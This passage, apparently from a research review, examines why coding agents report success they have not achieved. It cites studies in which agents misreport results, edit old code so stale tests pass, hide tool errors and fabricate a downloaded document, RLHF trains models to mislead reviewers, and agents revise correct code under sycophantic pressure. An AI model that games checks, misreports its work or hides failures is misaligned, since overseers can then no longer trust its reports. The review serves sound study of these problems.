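The instruction appeared to help in three projects and hurt in two. Mehta attributes the drops to test-writing using up the budget on hard tasks, but this is doubtful because each run could take up to 250 steps. The largest drop, ten percentage points in one project, amounts to five runs out of 50 and could easily be chance.

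The studies show that testing is expensive, but they don't show that agents skip tests for that reason. A model doesn't pay for its tokens, so any pressure to skip tests would have to come from something else, such as training that favours finishing early or a limit in the harness.

### When a narrow check stands in for a wide one

Bouzenia and colleagues compared how often agents claimed success with how often they succeeded. A run counted as a claimed success if the agent finished and reported the task complete. The researchers then reran the agent's set-up and compared the output with a reference result they had prepared by hand. They tested four agent designs, each with four models. Each cell in the table gives the claimed success rate, followed by the verified rate.

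| Agent | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73% / 9% | 98% / 6% | 49% / 3% | 93% / 23% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% / 9% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 57% | 87% / 63% |
| ExecutionAgent | 30% / 40% | 63% / 54% | 50% / 57% | 86% / 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | 77% / 54% | 97% / 75% | 94% / 91% | 97% / 94% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed it completed every task, but only 57 per cent of its results passed the researchers' checks. The gap was much wider with the two smaller GPT-5 models. ExecutionAgent appears to have claimed fewer successes than it achieved in two cells of the results table. But the claimed rates are averages over three runs and the researchers verified only one, so small differences in either direction mean little. AnalysisAgent's claims were more accurate partly because a second call to the model examined the output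 files before the agent could stop.

Many of the false successes began with a command that did succeed. Some agents had the analysis tool print its version number, then declared the task complete. Others ran the tool on a toy example, or compiled the project without analysing it.

Tests that agents write can miss errors because they print values instead of checking them. Chen and colleagues distinguish assertions, which raise an error if a value is wrong, from statements that only print a value. On the issues it solved with new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about five assertions and 20 such print statements. Printing is a sensible way to explore a program, but a script full of print statements can display the wrong answer and still finish without an error, so the model has to identify the error from the output.

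A check of the new feature can also miss regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. In *BOBA*, 38.5 per cent of the first failures in a chain were pure regressions, meaning the new feature passed all its hidden tests and only older behaviour broke. *TDAD* (2026) cites a study of about 33,000 pull requests written by agents, in which regressions and failures in the projects' automated checks were among the most common reasons for rejection.

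Running the project's whole test suite doesn't guarantee that the code works either. In one *BOBA* chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function for formatting lists. It ran the suite, and two tests of an older function failed because they were out of date. They checked a format that the user had deliberately changed two requests earlier. Fable 5 changed the older function to make them pass, which broke the behaviour the user had asked for, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

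### Tests that share the code's mistake

An agent that misreads a request is likely to write tests based on the same misreading. The tests then confirm that the code does what the agent thought the user wanted.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes such a case in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 was asked to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of them were each supposed to turn the function into a command when used alone. The next request was to make all three work together on one function.

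By then the agent was in a new conversation. It looked for older behaviour to preserve and concluded that there was none, because the decorators, which it had written itself in the previous request, had only just appeared in the project's history. It redesigned them and tested them in combination. After 41 tests passed, it reported that "Implementation and validation are complete", although a decorator used alone no longer registered a command.

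The second request didn't mention decorators used alone, so the agent's reading was understandable. Four of the nine other models broke the same behaviour on their first attempts. The agent's tests covered only the combined form, so they couldn't have caught the mistake.

A longer run doesn't necessarily correct a misreading. In one of Mehta's tasks, adding a certain kind of array to a table silently changed its type, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead tried to add a warning about a future change. It took 30 to 50 steps in each of five runs, and every patch failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

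### When the agent takes a wrong patch to be right

An agent may also stop because nothing has indicated that its patch might be wrong. Mehta compared how often each model submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
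| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, even on the 19 tasks where it failed every time, and 44 per cent of the patches passed. Mehta didn't measure what the agents told the user or which tests they ran, so the submissions don't show whether GPT-5 claimed to have tested its patches.

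Mehta argues that these repeated failures come from one misinterpretation that the model forms again in each run. The array example fits this explanation well, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-5's failed patches for the same task had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to different tasks. But patches for the same bug tend to change the same lines whether or not they are correct. GPT-5's average similarity over all tasks was 0.29, so if Mehta used the same measure for both figures, the failed patches were not unusually alike.

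A faulty test would also make every patch fail. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found faulty tests, including some that reject correct fixes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports known defects in more than 16 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. The audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so the other tasks may contain further defects. Mehta found eight tasks that no model solved in any run and describes them as traps for interpretation, but some of them may have bad tests.

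GPT-5's true success rate could therefore be higher than 44 per cent. It could also be lower, since *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in the same benchmark with too few tests, which can let wrong patches pass.

Another experiment by Mehta has this problem to a lesser degree. Mehta applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Each model still edited the code in 60 to 90 per cent of its runs, with GPT-5 doing so least often. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug could have discovered that it was gone, so many of these agents either didn't try or ignored what they found. However, the bug report also strongly implied that there was something to fix.

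Reading the finished code again doesn't reliably expose a mistake. *BOBA* asked ten models to review 2,180 implementations each, half of them wrong, and their verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time. Seven models accepted most of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. The test was hard because whoever wrote each wrong implementation had already considered it good enough to submit.

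Agents did better when told there was a mistake. In a separate experiment, five models repaired between 29 and 45 per cent of their failed requests in one round when told only that verification had failed. When the ten main models received this message after every failed request, the share of chains they completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent. The agents could therefore fix at least some of the mistakes, and had submitted the code because they didn't know it was wrong.

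### Which causes also explain a confident report

A broken environment or a test suite that takes a lot of time or compute can explain why a test is missing, but not why the agent reports that the code works, since it could say that it had not run the test. A narrow check or a test based on a misreading can explain both the missing test and the report. In that case, the agent has a passing result and no sign of an error, so it may report success without hiding anything it has seen, though its report can still claim too much, as with the plugin.

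The best evidence on whether agents disclose an obstacle comes from outside coding. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine and economics, and made each task impossible to complete as asked. In one group of tasks, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but every tool for reading the file returned an error. On average, 62.5 per cent of the answers mentioned neither the failure nor any other source for the information. The rate ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2.

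In another group of tasks, the agent had to download a document but had no download tool. It did not mention the failure in 72 per cent of these tasks, and in 22 per cent it wrote a document itself and passed it off as the real one.

Agents in the file-reading tasks left failures unreported partly because many of the tasks demanded a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, but agents still concealed the failure in a quarter to a half of their answers. Coding agents usually write their reports in free text, so they have more room to report problems than most of these agents had.

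A clear error message makes honesty more likely in some settings. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the main set of instructions. When the tool reported "ok" but blacked out the value, 45.3 per cent of the answers were dishonest. In those answers, the model either presented a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for declining.

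Guo and colleagues' agents also received error messages but usually didn't mention them. Their tasks were longer and they could search the web, so they had other ways to produce an answer, while Sethi and colleagues' model had no other way. The models also differed, so the two studies don't show what caused the difference.

Software tools can produce the same misleading "ok". The agent that reported "All clean" after running Biome may simply have chosen a bad filter.

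Other cases are harder to explain. *BOBA* examined 300 failed submissions from five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had included a test that the submission later failed in the hidden check. The last time the agent mentioned that test, it was still failing. Some of these agents may have thought the failure was old or unrelated to their change. But a missing environment, a narrow check or a shared misreading can't explain why an agent would leave out a failure it had seen and understood. Guo and colleagues suggest that training puts more weight on answers that look helpful and complete than on admitting gaps, though they didn't test this.

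## How does training on human feedback reward code that looks right?

RLHF could favour complete-looking answers, as Guo and colleagues suspect, because an answer's score depends on what people thought of similar answers. A fault in a program doesn't lower the score if the reviewer overlooks it, and a claim that the program works may raise the score.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Reviewers compare pairs of its answers, but they can't judge every answer it will write during training, so the reward model stands in for them. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The usual formula turns two of these numbers into a prediction of what a reviewer would choose:

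P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), converts any number into a probability. If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts an even split. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that reviewers will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Adding 5 to every reward would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

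Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that reviewers made. If reviewers pick A over B in a share P of many comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(P / (1 − P)). The formula doesn't include the reviewers' reasons, so choosing an answer because its program is correct counts as much as choosing it because its tone is reassuring.

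Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, normally subtracting a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the reward for an answer, ideal training would make the answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). When β is small, even a slight difference in reward changes the model's behaviour a great deal.

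The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the most compelling way to understand RLHF is through its effect on style. In its example, given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B with only pretraining names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model that has also gone through RLHF and other later training gives a short answer and stops. "This should work now" is also partly a matter of style, since a model can add it to any program without changing the code.

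### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes two answers that contain the same faulty, untested program. The confident answer says the program works, and the cautious answer says the model hasn't run it. Reviewers notice the fault 30 per cent of the time and then choose the cautious answer. When they miss the fault, they choose the confident answer 80 per cent of the time, because it sounds like a finished job.

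The confident answer therefore wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the comparisons. The reward gap that fits this win rate is ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24.

The effect of that small gap depends on the strength of the penalty, β. Suppose the model was equally likely to write either answer before RLHF. With β = 1, it would write the confident one 56 per cent of the time, in line with the reviewers' choices. With β = 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 11, and it would write the confident one 92 per cent of the time.

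Better reviewing reduces the advantage and eventually reverses it:

| Share of faults that reviewers notice | Comparisons the confident answer wins | Its reward advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 90% | 8% | −2.44 |

Once reviewers notice more than 37.5 per cent of the faults, training favours the answer that admits the program hasn't run.

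But this assumes that every program is faulty. If a program works, reviewers have no fault to notice, and the confident answer would win 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish working programs from faulty ones will learn a single average gap for both. If f is the share of programs that are faulty and d is the share of faults that reviewers notice, the confident answer wins 0.8 × (1 − f × d) of all comparisons.

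If half of the programs are faulty, reviewers would have to notice 75 per cent of the faults to remove the confident sentence's advantage. If fewer than 37.5 per cent are faulty, the advantage remains even if reviewers notice every fault. A reward model that can recognise some faults by itself would do better, because it could score the confident sentence lower on those programs.

The result of training on human feedback depends heavily on how often reviewers catch faults in the code and which wording they prefer when they miss them. Researchers have studied both, mostly in separate experiments.

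### An experiment with wrong programs and hurried reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They compared the same models on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems. The model reads a problem and writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the problem's tests. Each problem has 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate reference solutions.

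The other task was reading comprehension. Llama-2-7B received a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice.

For the programming task, the researchers hired computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They dropped those who cheated or were careless during a trial phase, which left ten reviewers. Each had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per answer. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers drew 250 problems or questions for each task.

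| Task and reward used in training | Change in how often reviewers approved an answer | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that reviewers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

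Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In a later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll measured the starting programming model at 35 per cent correct, close to the original result. They put the original figures for the reading task with the general reward model at about 52 per cent correct before training and 50 per cent after, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

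The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions are equally hard in both cases. About 100 of them are programming problems.

The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, against 540 for the earlier ones, and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten reviewers still did worse on the trained model's programs. The p-value for the increase in their errors was 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the programming result is less certain than the size of the change suggests.

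### What the programming model was trained to do

In the programming half of the study, Wen and colleagues replaced the usual RLHF reward model with a rule, because there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, and 0 if it didn't. They ranked a test as simple if many programs from the starting model could pass it. A program that passed those two tests and failed the other 32 received the same reward as one that passed them all.

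Human behaviour shaped the rule behind this reward, although the reward included no person's judgement of any program. In a pilot study, reviewers had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. When the researchers compared the rule with the verdicts of real reviewers, the correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts, so the rule matched them somewhat better than full correctness did.

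The reading task was closer to standard RLHF. One of its reward models was trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies.

The programming result is therefore evidence about what happens when training rewards whatever passes the kind of quick check people make. It applies only to code. The model wrote programs without a message to the user, so the training neither rewarded nor punished claims that the code worked.

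### How the programs changed

After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that a reviewer wrote, usually three to five. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, against 58.3 per cent for the starting model's program, but only the starting model's program failed the reviewer's own tests.

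Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict which tests people would run. A simpler possible explanation is that training rewarded programs that handle simple inputs, which are the inputs that reviewers try when they are in a hurry.

The trained model also made fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first. In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The program must work out whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. Before training, the model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and the reviewer easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program checked its position in the queue first. The reviewer approved it after it passed all five of their tests, but it was still wrong.

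The wrong programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into small named parts, and more complicated branches and loops. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the trained model's programs tended to pass.

Some of these changes, such as checking for the front of the queue, would improve a correct program. But the reviewers had been using slips like a missing check as a sign of deeper faults, and the training removed the slips without fixing those faults.

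### Training on a better reward

Wen and colleagues ran a control in which the reward matched what they wanted. They rewarded the programming model only if its program passed all the tests, and the reading model only if its answer was correct. Reviewers then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

Correctness now improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that reviewers approved increased far less than under the original rewards. On the programming task, the reviewers' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was correct.

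This is good evidence that gaps in the first reward caused much of the damage, since optimising for the better reward did not make wrong programs as persuasive. For code, training on the better reward is a form of RLVR with a thorough test suite. The original two-test reward was also an automatic check, so the quality of the check mattered more than whether a person or a program ran it.

The reading model's results showed that correct verdicts and good explanations need separate rewards. In the control, training rewarded the model only for its choice of answer, and its arguments were generally unconvincing, which left many reviewers unsure. By the same logic, rewarding a model only for code that passes tests does not directly train it to describe its testing accurately.

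### A failed replication

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. On the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument for one of them, but not the story, so it could not check whether the argument was true.

During training, the model saw only the opening of each story because the software cut the text after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified between 86 and 89 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. A model can still learn to sound right when the missing text prevents it from learning to answer correctly.

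They then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, required the model to reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as training raised the reward, the opposite of the original finding.

In a further run, the researchers removed the story text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or on how they had prompted it.

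*Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend the design. They argue that people with little time can't check a long document either, and that widely used training software often shortens its inputs. Both points are reasonable, but a hurried reviewer can at least search the story for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The original paper also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning the missing text. The reading results should not count as evidence about well-run RLHF.

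The programming results hold up better. The software cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense code with few helper functions, which would explain part of the loss of readability. Still, the critics write in the longer version that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the programming effect. They did not repeat the programming training or any of the human reviews.

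The control with the better reward also suggests that the cuts don't explain everything. It probably used the same limits, but only the run with the two-test reward made wrong programs much more convincing.

### What reviewers prefer when they miss an error

None of this shows whether people would choose "it works" over "I have not run it". The closest evidence comes from ratings of ordinary prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), paid annotators judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models. One group rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes or repetition.

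Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most. Factual errors lowered it far less, as did misrepresenting information in the request. Part of the reason may be that factual errors take more effort to spot. Annotators would have had to look up the facts, and they agreed less closely on these errors than on refusals, which are obvious at a glance.

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive.

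By the researchers' count, the cautious texts had fewer factual errors than the texts written without such instructions. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Yet the annotators marked more errors in them, apparently taking the uncertain tone as a sign of error.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the texts. This doesn't prove that tone raised the quality ratings, because a good text may also seem more assertive. The experiment on factual errors is stronger evidence, since the researchers changed the tone themselves and compared the annotators' marks with their own.

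If the same thing happens with code, the two quantities in the worked example are not independent. Saying "It works" could make reviewers less likely to notice the fault, as well as more likely to prefer the answer when they miss it. The break-even point of 37.5 per cent would therefore be harder to reach for confident answers.

There are good reasons to be careful with this comparison. To produce a cautious tone, Hosking and colleagues told the model to write defensively, as if it didn't know the subject, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent. They left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining texts may still have been irritating to read. An experienced programmer, however, might value a short, specific statement such as "I have not run this". The annotators also weren't choosing software that they would later have to use.

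Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same rated quality. They call this result preliminary. It is weak evidence that RLHF made the model more assertive, because they compared different companies' models rather than one model before and after RLHF.

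### How reward models score a hedge

The available tests suggest that reward models tend to favor confident answers, as their reviewers do, although a reward model could in principle correct for some of its reviewers' mistakes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five open reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. They took questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and wrote each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

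A reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five models usually reversed the last two, scoring the direct wrong answer above the hedged one. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when only that answer contained the hedge.

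In a second test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. This follows earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who used ratings from 0 to 10. A well-calibrated reward model would favour "high" when it had identified the correct answer and "low" when it had not. The correlation between the favoured label and whether the model had identified the correct answer ranged from almost zero, for the oldest model, to 0.35 for the best.

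The penalty for hedging might have been justified if the reward models were using hedges as evidence that an answer was wrong. Fein and colleagues tested how far the penalty could be separated from judgements of correctness. For each model, they measured the average difference in internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that difference from the model's calculations.

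The penalty shrank in all five models. The models still scored direct wording above hedged wording when they had ranked the answers correctly, but they now did the reverse when they had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 per cent. The penalty was therefore mostly a response to the wording, and the models didn't need it to maintain their accuracy.

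The same study suggests that such biases can change as developers work on them. An older reward model favoured long answers, as many reviewers do. Developers curated the training data of several newer models to prevent this, and some of those favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one. A preference for confidence persists in reward models that developers have already corrected for other faults, though it isn't an unavoidable result of RLHF.

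None of the test questions involved a coding agent describing its work. A reward model might score "I have not run the tests", which reports what the agent did, differently from "I'm not entirely sure", which expresses doubt about an answer. Fein and colleagues also didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so their results don't show how much of the bias a trained assistant would pick up.

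### From small models to current assistants

Wen and colleagues' programming model wrote short solutions to puzzles and got about two-thirds of them wrong. A current coding agent edits large projects, can run its own tests, and has usually been trained with RLVR as well as RLHF. Its developers can also afford better reviewers than students with ten minutes per program.

Some of these differences offset each other. More capable reviewers notice more faults, but a change spread over a dozen files takes longer to check than a single short program. A capable agent is also most likely to have already fixed the faults that a tool or a first run would reveal. The important measure is how many of the remaining faults reviewers catch, and none of these studies measures that for a current assistant.

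The students did better than the reviewers in the worked example. They withheld approval from about 70 per cent of the starting model's wrong programs and 52 per cent of the trained model's. Both rates are well above the break-even point of 37.5 per cent, so the cautious answer would have won if every program had been wrong.

But about a third of the programs were correct. With 65 per cent of programs faulty and the same invented 80 per cent preference for confidence, the formula predicts that the confident answer would win 43 per cent of comparisons before training and 53 per cent after it. In this rough calculation, making the code harder to fault was enough to turn a penalty for saying "it works" into a reward. The calculation counts every unsure verdict as a noticed fault, which makes the students look somewhat better at noticing faults than they were.

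The formula also implies that a more capable model, whose code usually works, can get more reward by always saying that it works. In *BOBA*, only 8.6 per cent of agents' submissions failed the hidden tests. At that rate, the confident answer would win 73 per cent of comparisons even if reviewers caught every fault. An assistant that always says its code works is reflecting its general record, so the statement gives the user no information about the program in front of them.

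This would not happen if reviewers preferred an honest statement about testing whenever they saw no fault in the code. It would also be less likely if the reward model could recognise particular faulty programs, since saying "it works" about those would then get a lower reward. Current reward models may be much better at this than the small ones that researchers can examine, but the five in Fein and colleagues' study did not include companies' own reward models.

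Reviewers also need the transcript to check whether an agent that reports "all tests pass" ran any tests. A reviewer who sees only the final message can't tell a true report from an invented one, so both get the same reward. This is similar to the case of the reward model that wasn't given the story, and it could happen even in a carefully run project if the developers collect only comparisons of final messages.

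Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback. They doubt that this evidence applies to paid reviewers, whom a company can give time, tools and instructions. Feedback from users also encourages sycophancy, since users reward agreement with their own views.

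The habit may begin before RLHF. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text in which programmers share code and say it should work, and a model could learn to say the same. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give one model the same coding tasks before and after RLHF and compare its reports with its transcripts. Wen and colleagues compared a programming model before and after RLHF, but it wrote no reports.

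## How does seeking the user's approval affect an assistant's code and advice?

Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what is correct. It requires a cue from the user, such as an opinion, a complaint or an obvious hope. Overclaiming can occur without such a cue, as when agents in OverclaimBench claimed to have read files they had never opened, though no user had expressed a view about those files.

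Researchers usually detect sycophancy by asking the same question twice and changing only what the user seems to believe. If the answer changes, the user's view has influenced it.

### Forms it takes in programming

A user may misdiagnose a problem. Suppose a web page loads slowly because of a huge image, but the user is sure the database is to blame. A sycophantic assistant rewrites the database query. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) recommends treating a user's unverified explanation as one possible cause to investigate, because the explanation is not itself evidence.

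*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested how an extremely sycophantic assistant affects beginners, who had to find deliberate errors in machine-learning code. A separate AI system inferred what each user believed, and the researchers instructed the assistant to affirm those beliefs even when they were wrong. The researchers concluded that sycophantic assistants mislead novices. Because the sycophancy came from the instructions, the experiment doesn't show how sycophantic ordinary assistants are.

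An assistant may also drop a correct objection under pressure. For example, it warns that a change will delete customer records, the user insists that it won't, and the assistant apologises and makes the change.

Praise for weak code is harder to measure, since quality is partly a matter of taste. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) uses code smells, which are features that suggest a design problem, such as an overlong function. It measures how often a model's verdict on the same code changes with the prompt, and how often the model agrees with an incorrect prompt. The second measure is the better sign of sycophancy, because a verdict can also become more accurate when it changes.

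Finally, an assistant may announce success because the user is clearly waiting for it. In a single transcript, this looks the same as overclaiming for other reasons. To isolate this effect, researchers would have to give an agent the same unfinished task with a neutral user and with an impatient one, then compare the reports. No published study appears to have done this.

### Mistaken complaints about working code

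The most detailed measurements for code come from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026). Bui, who works at Google, tested five of the company's Gemini models. In one experiment, a model read a finished patch and judged whether it met each requirement of the task. A simulated user then objected without naming a failing case, and the model judged the patch again.

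The models reversed 744 (12.2 per cent) of 6,074 correct judgements that a requirement was met. On one of the two benchmarks, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 8.9 per cent for the newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon. On the other, Argon's rate was slightly higher than Flash-Lite's.

A complaint is some evidence of a fault, so a small drop in a model's confidence is reasonable. But the models' confidence fell about as much for requirements the patch met as for those it didn't. They still had the patch and could have checked it for a fault.

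In another experiment, agents wrote and tested code over several turns with a simulated user who sometimes made mistaken complaints. Depending on the model, the agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80 per cent of these complaints. Most of the edits did no damage, but somebody still has to review them. On one benchmark, Argon edited the code after 57.9 per cent of mistaken complaints but made it fail a requirement it had previously met after only 7.9 per cent.

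Bui also tested how agents responded to complaints about patches they had already submitted. A reviewer challenged one requirement, and a hidden test determined whether the complaint was right. When the complaint was wrong, agents using four of the models broke the requirement between 9.1 and 21.2 per cent of the time.

Telling a model to stand firm is a poor solution. On difficult exam questions, stronger instructions made models resist more wrong hints but also reject more correct ones. In unfinished coding work, such instructions led Gemini 3.5 Flash to leave its code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports, though there were only about a dozen of these.

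A better approach was to have the agent record its claims, checks and confidence before it read the complaint, and to give it a rule for using that record. With both, false reversals in patch review fell to one in 6,130. But the patch hadn't changed and the complaint contained nothing new, so an agent could do well by repeating its earlier verdict.

A trial on reports and calculations is more informative about why agents give way. Agents spoiled 54.7 per cent of 75 sound drafts after receiving mistaken complaints about them. The figure was 45.3 per cent when agents recorded their checks after reading the complaint, and 12.0 per cent when they recorded them beforehand. The complaint apparently influenced how agents assessed their earlier checks. Agents with the earlier record still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without it.

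These users were simulated and their objections were brief. A real user often mixes a valid point with a mistaken one in the same message, which is harder to handle.

### Requests to keep improving finished code

A user can also press for changes without claiming that anything is wrong. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to refactor clean code. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.

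The researchers tested five models on 60 Java programs, 50 of them short algorithms and ten of them highly graded student projects. A simulated developer sent each model ten requests in a row for every program, without ever saying what to change or why. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. Most measures of code quality improved after the first request and then levelled off, but later edits kept adding code.

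Whether this is sycophancy is debatable. An agent that follows a user's instruction is not endorsing a false belief, although each new request implies that something still needs improving. The agents could also refuse, and one replied, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated."

But refusals often didn't last. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop editing the short algorithms, after about three turns on average. It resumed when the requests continued, and the lines it changed after first stopping came to 6.7 times the length of the original program.

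Agents gave way most clearly when they said that the code needed no more changes but edited it anyway. Jiang and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7 per cent of the turns in which it made such a statement about the student projects, and in 24.3 per cent of such turns for the algorithms.

Those percentages are unreliable. The researchers found the statements with a keyword search, and its reported accuracy implies about 600 matches, of which about 170 came with an edit. They counted those 170 turns as false alarms when evaluating the search, but they also counted them as contradictions. In some of them, the agent may simply have described the code as already in good shape and made one small fix.

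### Which stage of training is responsible

Sharma and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that human feedback encourages sycophancy. They found that assistants trained with it often agreed with users' stated views and abandoned correct answers when challenged. After allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

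But other researchers found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of this disagreement by measuring whether a model defers to a claim in the question separately from whether it gives in to an objection.

Researchers tested 13 versions of open models, from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. They measured deference by putting a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and recording how much it raised the probability of B. They measured surrender by letting the model answer and then objecting.

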